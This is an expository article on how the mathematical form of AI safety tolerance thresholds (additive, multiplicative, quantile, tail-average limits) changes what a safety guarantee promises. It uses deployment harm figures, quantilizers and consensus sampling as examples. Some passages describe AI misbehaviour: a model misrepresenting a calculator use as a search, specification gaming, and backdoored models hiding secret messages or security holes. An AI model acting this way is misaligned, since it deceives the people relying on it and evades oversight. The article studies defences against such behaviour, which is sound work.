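# How the form of a tolerance threshold changes what an AI safety guarantee promises

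## What a tolerance threshold says

A tolerance threshold sets how much harm an AI system may cause and still pass a safety decision, such as a decision to release it or continue training it. Requiring zero harm would rule out almost every system, since anything that millions of people use will sometimes fail some of them. A common alternative is to let the new system be slightly worse than an existing one, up to a stated allowance. European transport regulation sets that allowance at zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the regulation's GAMAB principle (from the French for "overall at least as good"), a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

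When the allowance is greater than zero, its mathematical form matters. The allowance can be a fixed amount, a ratio, a limit on how often losses may exceed a given size, or a limit on the average loss in the worst cases. Two of these forms can look equally cautious but differ by a factor of two thousand in the harm they permit.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of rule that people in AI safety call "thresholds". A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, usually in terms of the likelihood and severity of a harm. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon. If a model has that ability, its developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

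*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls capability thresholds the most common approach in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Numerical tolerances are rare in these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

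A practical reason for this is that an evaluator can test today whether a model can do something, while the probability that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe depends on who is trying and what else stands in the way. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is a stand-in for risk and leaves out external circumstances such as the threat landscape, which makes it harder for a company to justify its safeguards or judge how strong they must be.

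The limits defined below are all risk thresholds, because each constrains a probability or a loss. A capability threshold supports a promise about harm only if a further argument links the capability to a rate of harm. That argument rests on very uncertain estimates for catastrophic misuse, but for everyday failures, such as a chatbot lying about what it has done, developers can count how often they happen.

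### The parts of a comparison

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a count. Before releasing a model, the company takes recent conversations with its deployed model, removes that model's reply, and has the new model write a new one. Automated graders then look for undesired behaviour in both sets of replies.

The baseline is the model already in service. Its harm rate, p0, is the probability that one use of it causes harm. The candidate is the new model, with harm rate p1. The tolerance is the amount by which p1 may exceed p0.

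Many developers now judge a system by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Ziosi and colleagues found that these developers use very different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's. The choice matters because if the baseline is always the latest model, each release can pass while the total risk gradually rises, a pattern the researchers call the "boiling frog" dynamic.

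The harm rate also depends on what counts as one use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and in 0.07% of users active in a given week. Those figures describe the state of the users, not harm done by the model, but a harm rate can vary with the unit in the same way. A model could meet a limit of 0.05% per message and exceed it per user. A criterion therefore has to name its unit to meet the standard in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on the verdict.

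A harm rate counts failures regardless of their severity. Let L denote the loss from one use, measured in money, injuries or a toxicity score, with L equal to zero when nothing goes wrong. The harm rate is then the probability that L is greater than zero.

### The promise and the test

A promise that the candidate's harm rate is at most 0.001 above the baseline's concerns the true rates p0 and p1, which nobody observes. A test shows only what happened in a sample, such as 12 failures in 100,000 conversations, and a lucky sample can make a bad system look good.

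The confidence level connects the two. Its symbol is 1 − η, and it is the probability that the procedure which certifies the limit does not certify a system that breaks it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) gives the general form, with η in place of the paper's own symbol:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − η

Here D is the data, a(D) is the model the learning algorithm returns from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour, scaled so that any value above zero breaks the limit. A promise that p1 exceeds p0 by at most 0.001 fits this form with g = p1 − p0 − 0.001. The paper requires the limit to hold only with high probability because, in general, nobody can guarantee that a machine learning system will never misbehave.

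α is a share of bad outcomes, and readers easily mistake η for one too. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an organisation that wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. Here α is 7.5%, the share of answers that may be more toxic than that. η is 5%, the chance that an unrepresentative sample led the organisation to approve a chatbot that fails this requirement. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would lower η to 0.1% but leave α at 7.5%.

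Some methods offer a guarantee on the average instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe system to decide how far an untested one may depart from it. It guarantees that the expected loss stays within the user's tolerance, where the expectation also averages over the samples that could have been drawn. Suppose the tolerance is a harm rate of 0.01. A procedure that returned a harmless system nine times in ten, and a system with a harm rate of 0.1 one time in ten, would satisfy an average guarantee because its harm rate averages 0.01. It would fail a guarantee at 95% confidence, because one release in ten would exceed the limit.

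Neither kind of guarantee holds if the sample comes from the wrong population. Zollo and colleagues state that the test data must come from the same distribution that the model will face in use. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates suggest how much this matters. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the worst miss for one model was far larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They trace most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed.

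### Four forms and a cap

In the table, δ is a fixed margin, R a fixed ratio, c a fixed rate and ℓ a fixed size of loss.

| Form | Limit | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Additive limit | p1 ≤ p0 + δ | The candidate's harm rate is at most δ above the baseline's. |
| Multiplicative limit | p1 ≤ R × p0 | The candidate causes harm at most R times as often as the baseline. |
| Quantile limit (value at risk) | Pr(L > ℓ) ≤ α | At most a fraction α of uses cause a loss greater than ℓ. |
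| Tail average (CVaR) | average of L over the worst fraction α of uses ≤ ℓ | The worst fraction α of uses cost at most ℓ each on average. |
| Absolute cap | p1 ≤ c | The candidate's harm rate is at most c, whatever the baseline does. |

Older industries often use absolute caps. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that any failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

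The quantile limit and the tail average don't mention a baseline either, but the loss L can itself be a comparison with one. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) considers a service that sends some inputs to a simpler model instead of an accurate one. The loss is the increase in error caused by the switch, and in one setting it may exceed 1.0 units on at most 20% of the switched inputs. Conversely, Prinster and colleagues start from a baseline, but their tolerance caps the candidate's expected loss, and the baseline supplies the data.

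### A worked example

Suppose the operator of a service that handles 10 million conversations a week is choosing between an additive limit with δ = 0.001 and a multiplicative limit with R = 1.5. Both sound modest. The additive limit permits the harm rate to rise by δ, which is one extra harm per thousand conversations. The multiplicative limit permits it to rise by (R − 1) × p0, which is half the baseline rate p0. Multiplying each increase by 10 million gives the extra harms permitted per week.

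| Baseline harm rate p0 | Baseline harms a week | Extra harms under the additive limit | Extra harms under the multiplicative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.002 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 10,000 | 5 |

The two limits cross where δ = (R − 1) × p0, which gives

p0 = δ / (R − 1) = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.

The additive limit is stricter when the baseline rate p0 is above 0.002, and the multiplicative limit is stricter when p0 is below it. An operator therefore needs a rough estimate of p0 to know how strict the chosen limit is.

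Measured rates can fall below that point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that in 0.048% of them the user had visibly taken on a distorted picture of reality, for instance by acting on a false belief. The true figure is probably higher, according to the paper. At the measured rate, the service in the example would start from 4,800 cases a week. The additive limit would let the total reach 14,800, and the multiplicative limit would let it reach 7,200.

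In the top row of the table, a ratio that sounds moderate permits half a million extra harms a week. The bottom row shows the opposite problem, because δ allows ten harms a week to become ten thousand. A smaller δ would prevent this, but someone would have to choose it with the low baseline in mind.

Fixed margins are sometimes used where they no longer fit. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tests whether AI agents can audit medical prediction models, and its scoring program accepts an agent's figure if it is within 0.10 of the reference value. One reference value is 0.0043, so an answer of 0.104 would pass despite being about 24 times the reference value. The paper lists this as a known limitation of the margin. These numbers are audit scores, not harm rates, but the arithmetic is the same as in the bottom row.

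### Rare failures and heavy tails

A harm rate is near zero when an ordinary user would never expect to encounter the failure. At a rate of one in a million conversations, a person who had ten conversations a day would wait about 270 years for the failure on average, but it would happen ten times a week across the service in the example.

Like a single user, a test covers far fewer queries than the whole service handles, so it can miss rare failures that the service will probably produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If every use fails with the same probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing the failure,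 while a week of 10 million conversations has a more than 99.99% chance. Even the method OpenAI describes, which replays real traffic, cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

"Heavy-tailed" describes the size of harms, not their number. Most fires in a city are confined to a kitchen, but one that destroys a whole district can cost more than all the others that year. Losses are heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average, or even make it infinite. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes catastrophic risk modelling as dealing with such losses, where rare extreme events make up most of the total risk.

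It is less certain whether losses from AI already follow such a pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses grow, and warns that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if little is done about extreme risks. When a single loss can be far larger than all the others combined, an insurer that sells more policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

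Safety decisions tend to meet both conditions. Frequent failures show up in testing, so developers find and fix them first, and the serious failures that remain at release are mostly rare. The damage from each one grows as people let the system do more. For example, a wrong answer in a chat does less harm than a wrong action by an agent with access to a company's accounts.

Suppose the service in the example causes 10,000 harms in a week, of which 9,999 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. That one harm accounts for about 91% of the damage. Suppose a candidate also causes 10,000 harms, but two cost $1 million each and the rest $10. Its harm rate equals the baseline's, so it meets both the additive and multiplicative limits without using any of the allowed increase, even though it does nearly twice the damage.

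## Additive limits: a fixed amount of extra harm

An additive limit, p1 ≤ p0 + δ, caps the number of extra harms that a new system may cause. If people use the system N times, the expected number of harms is N × p0 under the baseline and N × p1 under the candidate. Multiplying the limit by N gives

N × p1 − N × p0 ≤ N × δ.

The baseline rate does not appear on the right-hand side, so the additive limit allowed the same 10,000 extra harms a week in every row of the worked example.

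"Expected" means on average over many such weeks. If conversations fail independently and the expected number of harms is 10,000, the actual number will usually be within about 200 of that. The number varies far more when failures share a cause. A fault that causes a harm in each of the 10 million conversations, but only one week in a thousand, also averages 10,000 harms a week, so it counts the same under the additive limit.

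The rate p1 is an average over everything users ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewordings of each and found that small changes in wording affect the probability of a harmful answer. Multiplying N by a rate measured on one query can therefore give a badly wrong count of harmful answers. The paper's estimates over many queries accurately predicted the risk on unseen queries.

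### Counting victims and dollars

An upgrade that raises a harm rate from 10% to 10.1% adds as many harms as one that raises it from one in a million to 1,001 in a million. A hospital that has to treat the victims, or a company that has to compensate them, has no reason to prefer one upgrade to the other, and an additive limit treats the two upgrades the same. With additive limits, a company with several services can also add up N × δ for each to get a ceiling on its total extra harm, without knowing any baseline rate.

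When harms differ in size, the same limit can apply to the average loss per use:

E[L1] ≤ E[L0] + δ

Here L0 and L1 are the losses under the baseline and the candidate, E is the average, and δ is now an amount of money. A margin of one cent would block the earlier candidate that lost a million dollars twice a week instead of once, because its average loss is about ten cents per conversation higher.

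Reinforcement learning has a version of this limit for reward. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) allows a new policy's expected return to fall below the baseline policy's by at most a fixed amount.

A limit on average harm allows the extra harm to fall on one group. If 1% of conversations are in Welsh and δ is 0.001, the harm rate in Welsh could rise by 0.1, or ten percentage points, as long as the rate in other languages stayed the same. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives each group of uses its own tolerance. The old model stays in service unless the evidence establishes that the new model's average score does not fall by more than the tolerance in any group.

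### When the baseline is close to zero

Dividing the additive limit by p0 shows how large a relative increase it permits:

p1 / p0 ≤ 1 + δ / p0

With δ = 0.001, the permitted increase depends on the baseline as follows.

| Baseline harm rate p0 | Highest p1 that passes | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 1,001 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.001000001 | 1,000,001 |

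At a baseline of one in a million, the harm rate can rise a thousandfold and still pass. The highest passing rate is almost the same in the last two rows because p0 adds almost nothing to δ. At baselines this low, the limit is in effect an absolute cap at δ, and a pass no longer shows whether safety got better or worse.

The limit also does little to protect past improvements. If a developer cuts the harm rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the limit for the next model falls only from 0.0011 to 0.001001. The next model could lose the whole hundredfold improvement, cause harm at about ten times the original rate of one in 10,000, and still pass.

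Some guarantees are written as caps. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) requires that the expected value of a chosen measure, such as the error rate on an earlier task, be at most δ after any update. The formula has no baseline term, so the guarantee is possible only if the original model meets the cap. An additive limit has no such condition, because an unchanged model always passes. If p0 were 0.02, the model already in service would fail a cap of 0.001, while an additive limit with the same δ would allow anything up to 0.021. When p0 is near zero, the baseline easily meets the cap, and nearly the same models pass under either rule.

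### A thousandfold rise from almost nothing

A defender of the additive limit can reply that a tiny risk may still be tiny after it grows a thousandfold. This is correct for a small deployment with mild failures. Suppose a museum's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a year, and a failure means giving the wrong opening time. If the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chatbot goes from an average of one wrong answer every thousand years to one a year. It would be unreasonable to block an otherwise better chatbot because of that increase.

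If a billion people each have one conversation a week, the same rise takes the service from 1,000 harms a week to a million. Even a single user who has ten conversations a day would notice, because they would meet a failure every 100 days on average. But a thousandfold rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion would take this service from one failure in about 19 years to one a week, which is still negligible if the failures are wrong opening times. So the reply is right that a ratio alone cannot show whether a rise matters, but it does not justify a margin of 0.001 for a billion users.

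Growth can also change the rate itself, because new users may ask different things. A larger number of queries is also more likely to include some with an unusually high chance of triggering a failure. Jones and colleagues use percentiles to track this. The query at the 99th percentile of risk indicates the highest risk to expect among 100 queries, and the one at the 99.99th percentile indicates the highest to expect among 10,000.

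Even if use doesn't grow, the reply can fail when harm is more severe. If a system with the museum's 1,000 uses a year controlled industrial equipment, and each failure cost $1 billion, the same rise in the harm rate would increase the expected loss from $1 million a year to $1 billion. If an operator accepts one extra cent of expected loss per use, the margin on the harm rate is $0.01 divided by the cost of a failure, which is 0.001 for a $10 failure and one in 100 billion for a $1 billion failure.

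*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a fixed error rate, ε. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one has to show that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate. Because nobody can predict the errors' effects, it assumes that each error has the worst possible result. The error rate is then tolerable only where the actions available to the system cannot cause unacceptable harm in a few steps.

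### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 report on how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania also covered suicidal planning and emotional attachment to the chatbot. For all three, OpenAI estimated how much a GPT-5 update had reduced undesired answers, meaning answers that did not fully comply with its guidelines. At the time, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. By September 2026, it reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Multiplying the shares by these totals gives the counts below.

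| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People a week at 800 million users | People a week at 1.2 billion users | Reduction in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 | about 80% |

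The counts for 1.2 billion users assume that the shares have stayed the same, although OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially. The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) did the same calculation for suicidal planning with 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week.

To count harms, or even undesired answers, we also need to know the share of these people whom the model answered badly. OpenAI published the relative reduction in real traffic but not the starting rate. Suppose that 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning received an undesired answer before the update, and that the 65% reduction applies to users as well as to answers. The update would then have cut the number of users who received one from 120,000 a week to 42,000. If the starting share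 was 1%, the number would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200. The relative reduction is 65% in both cases, but the weekly number falls by 78,000 people in the first and 7,800 in the second.

OpenAI's tests do not provide the missing share, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. It states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time. That result does not support LBC's conclusion that tens of thousands of users would be left with an undesirable response.

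The ratio is easier to measure than the count. If OpenAI's detector misses half of the relevant conversations both before and after an update, and misses good and bad answers equally, the 65% reduction is still correct, but the estimated number of people affected is too low by a factor of two.

Absolute and relative changes can rank the same results differently. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut disallowed answers from 72.7% to 7.4% on the mental health test and from 49.3% to 2.4% on the emotional reliance test. Mental health improved more in percentage points (65.3 against 46.9), but emotional reliance improved more in relative terms (95% against 90%). On the extremism test, disallowed answers rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. That rise of 0.8 points is within an additive limit with a margin of one percentage point, but it is a relative increase of 12%, which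 exceeds a multiplicative limit of 1.1.

An additive limit can be loose for rare situations. With δ = 0.001 and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it permits 800,000 more people a week to receive an undesired answer. If 120,000 users with signs of suicidal planning already receive one, the limit would let that number rise to 920,000, or 77% of everyone in the group. For psychosis and mania, the limit could never be broken. Only 0.07% of users show those signs, so even if the old model answered all of them well and the new one answered all of them badly, the harm rate would rise by only 0.0007.

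A developer can avoid this by measuring the harm rate only among the users at risk. A margin of 0.01 among the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning permits 12,000 additional bad outcomes a week. To permit the same number across all 800 million users, the developer would need a margin of 0.000015, which few people would think of choosing directly.

### Setting the margin from a budget

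The margin should come from the total harm that the decision maker is willing to add. If B is the largest acceptable number of extra harms in a period and N is the expected number of uses in that period, then

δ = B / N.

A budget of 100 extra harms a week gives a margin of one in 100,000 for a service with 10 million weekly conversations, and one in 10 million for a service with a billion. If the limit is on expected loss, B is a sum of money and δ is the permitted extra loss per use.

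To keep the total extra harm under a fixed cap, the margin has to shrink as use grows. Suppose OpenAI had capped additional bad outcomes at 8,000 a week when it had 800 million users. The margin would have been 0.00001 per user. At 1.2 billion users, the same margin would allow 12,000, so it would have to fall by a third. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so a margin per conversation would have to fall faster. If the number of users grew by 50% and each had 20% more conversations, the total number of conversations would grow by 80% and the margin would have to fall by 44%.

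When a developer decides whether to release a model, N, the number of users, is a forecast. A model that adds 0.000008 to the harm rate per user would cause 6,400 additional bad outcomes a week at 800 million users, which is within the budget of 8,000. At 1.2 billion users, the same model would cause 9,600 and exceed the budget. The developer therefore has to set the margin for the highest use it expects, or repeat the decision when use passes the forecast.

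Small increases can also add up under an additive limit (the "boiling frog" dynamic). If each release is compared with the previous one, ten releases that each add δ raise the harm rate by 10δ. To keep the total increase within δ, a developer can compare every release with the original baseline or divide δ among the planned releases.

The budget and the measured rate must also use the same definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure probability under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. If the budget covers only harmful answers but the test also counts gibberish, the margin between the budget and the measured result is meaningless.

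One argument against a fixed budget is that the benefits of a service usually grow with its use, so B should grow in proportion to N, which leaves δ constant. People accept more road deaths in total when they drive more, for example. This argument is reasonable when the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit and the harms are small and separate. It is much weaker for harm to third parties, who may gain nothing from the extra use, and for disasters so large that society could not absorb several of them.

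A budget can also require a margin too small for tests to measure. The billion-conversation service with 100 permitted extra harms a week needs a margin of one in 10 million, which is one-fiftieth of the lowest rate that OpenAI's replay of real traffic can be expected to measure.

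## Multiplicative limits: a fixed ratio to the baseline

A multiplicative limit, p1 ≤ R × p0, caps the candidate's rate of harm at a fixed multiple of the baseline's. If the baseline never causes a harm, the candidate may never cause it either. If the baseline causes harm once in a million uses and R is 1.5, the candidate may cause it 1.5 times in a million. But the limit allows frequent harm when the baseline is already unsafe. If the baseline causes harm in 10% of uses, the same R allows the candidate to cause it in 15%.

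Ratios also compound across releases. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, ten releases under a limit of R = 1.5 can raise the harm rate about 58-fold.

### A ratio for every output

A limit on the overall harm rate does not control which harms occur. A stronger version applies the ratio to each output y separately:

P1(y) ≤ R × P0(y) for every y

Here P0(y) and P1(y) are the probabilities that the baseline and the candidate produce y. Summing over any set of outputs gives the same limit for the whole set, so the limit covers harms that nobody has defined or thought of. It also covers severity, because multiplying each probability by the loss that y causes and summing gives E[L1] ≤ R × E[L0]. The earlier candidate that lost a million dollars twice a week instead of once would fail this version at R = 1.5, although its overall harm rate equals the baseline's.

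The logarithm of the largest ratio P1(y) / P0(y) is the max-divergence, so this limit caps the max-divergence at log R. (KL divergence, which averages the log ratio, gives a weaker promise.)

The stronger version restricts good outputs as much as bad ones. If the baseline writes a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, a candidate with R = 10 can write it at most once in 100,000. But a developer can enforce the limit through how a system chooses its outputs, without measuring a harm rate.

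### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 for systems whose stated goal leaves out something that matters. *New paper*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post summarising Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. An agent that maximises expected profit picks the action with the highest estimate, however strange that action is.

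A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human trader might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. If there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q is 0.1, it picks one of the best 100. Here q is a share of actions ranked by profit, not a share of uses with large losses, so this is not a quantile limit despite the name.

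Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

This holds because the actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, and scaling that total up to 1 multiplies each of them by 1/q, while all other actions get zero. Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action, which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

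expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q.

A quantilizer meets a multiplicative limit with R = 1/q. Its expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's at q = 0.1 and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. At q = 0.1, it reaches the 10-fold limit only if all the costly actions rank in the top tenth. If cost is independent of profit, the expected cost is the same as the baseline's.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost has to cap each action's probability at D(a) / q, since all of the cost might come from that one action. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under this cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until it has used up all the probability.

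The guarantee covers a single choice, and Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a loss occurs only if a trader makes the same risky trade six days in a row, and a human trader, who provides the base distribution, makes that trade 5% of the time. The human would cause the loss in one out of 64 million six-day runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may make the trade up to 50% of the time, which would cause the loss in one out of 64 runs. The loss is then a million times more likely, even though each daily choice stays within the 10-fold limit.

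If each day's loss is separate and the losses add up, the total still rises at most 10-fold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* relies on a similar assumption, that the costs of different choices are independent, to extend quantilizers to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm finds the best such policy in polynomial time. The assumption fails when a loss depends on six trades together. An agent could instead rank whole six-day plans and pick from the top tenth, which restores the 10-fold limit but requires it to evaluate every plan in advance.

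The limit also doesn't protect hidden benefits. Suppose 90% of a trader's actions bring an unmeasured benefit of $1 and the other 10% cause an unmeasured loss of $9, so the two cancel out on average. If the loss-making actions rank highest on measured profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only those and loses $9 every time. The expected cost rises 10-fold, as the limit allows, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden losses can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee on overall performance.

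Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised the reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximising agent on all three tasks. Only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, did substantially better than plain imitation of human players. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The results therefore give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

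### Consensus sampling

A quantilizer requires a base distribution that people trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that requires only a group of models of which some are safe, even if nobody knows which. It addresses harms that no inspection of the output can reliably find, such as a security hole planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in an image.

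The method takes k models, the number s of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a whole number R. For each prompt it follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would write y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
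4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three would write y with the same probability, the method always accepts it. If one model would write y with probability 0.3 and the other two with probability 0.0001 each, the method accepts y only about 0.1% of the time, so it rarely accepts an output that only one model is likely to write.

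Let the risk of a model be the probability that it gives a harmful output to the prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of the method ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

In any one round, the chance of drawing y is the average of its probabilities under all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R × g(y). Because g(y) averages the s smallest values, it cannot be larger than the average probability of y under the s safest models. Summing over all harmful outputs proves the bound.

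The same quantity determines how often the method gives no answer. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a round ends with an acceptance. All R rounds fail with probability (1 − Z)^R. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of three models are safe, and those two have an overlap of 0.2. The overlap is the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs. Z is then at least 0.1, which gives the following figures.

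| R | Highest chance of no answer | Guaranteed ratio if the overlap is unknown | Guaranteed ratio if Z is at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 | 9.9 |

If the two safe models each have a risk of one in a million, the method's risk at R = 44 is at most 44 in a million. A user who knows about the overlap can lower that bound to below 10 in a million. The last column comes from the exact ratio, (1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z, which never exceeds 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a ratio below 1/Z.

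They consider a ratio tolerable because a safe model should be extremely unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal, and a multiple of that small risk is still small. One of their experiments shows how much the guarantee depends on the baseline risk being small. The models write random 64-bit strings, and a string counts as harmful if it contains a secret. A 16-bit secret appears by chance in one string out of 65,536, so even R = 5 allows it only about once in 13,000 strings, but a one-bit secret appears in half of all strings, so any R of 2 or more allows a model to output it every time.

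For the same reason, the method does little against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so even the safest models are unsafe on those prompts. The method works better against backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models to defeat it.

Kalai and colleagues also tested the method on an image model, using 30 prompts. One of the model's three versions hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a version at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and at R = 4 it always returned a picture. The test was small, and the attack was crude because the harmful version put all of its probability on a single picture.

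Repeated use weakens this guarantee as well. Each answer can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, which is 2 bits at R = 3. A 67-bit card number would therefore take at least 34 answers to leak in full.

The main practical obstacle is that two good language models may word a long answer so differently that they almost never produce the same text, in which case the method almost never answers. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and for short, tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas.

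*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers. After R rejections, it goes back to the rejected outputs that had the highest acceptance probabilities and returns one of them. The bound becomes

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that this fallback returns a harmful output. The new term does not shrink with the baseline's risk, so the variant may cause harms that the safe models never cause. The paper calls the term negligible, on the assumptions that most of the models are safe, that Z is greater than zero, and that R grows with a security parameter. For a fixed R, a positive Z is not enough. With Z = 0.001 and R = 9, the variant would use the fallback 99% of the time.

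In the paper's experiments with a safe majority, the original method gave no answer in 72% of runs, so the variant must have needed its fallback about as often. The paper reports that safe models wrote 83% of the variant's answers, against 20% for the original, but the 20% counts every run without an answer as a failure. An unsafe model's output got through in about 8% of runs with the original and 17% with the variant.

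### Copyright and near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a multiplicative limit to prevent copying. For a given copyrighted work, the baseline is a model trained without access to that work. Such a model could reproduce a long passage only by luck, and US copyright law permits accidental resemblance.

They call a model near access-free on a prompt if its max-divergence from this baseline is at most b bits, which means that no output is more than 2^b times likelier than under the baseline. Adding up over all outputs that resemble the work gives

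chance of copying ≤ 2^b × baseline's chance of copying.

At b = 3, for example, the model is at most eight times as likely to copy the work as a model that never saw it.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train one model on each half. The final model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then scales these up so that they add up to 1. Suppose that half of the time, each model recites a work it has memorised, and that otherwise the two behave identically. For each memorised work, the smaller probability is zero, so the final model never recites it. The remaining probabilities add up to one half, so they have to be doubled, which makes the ratio 2, or one bit.

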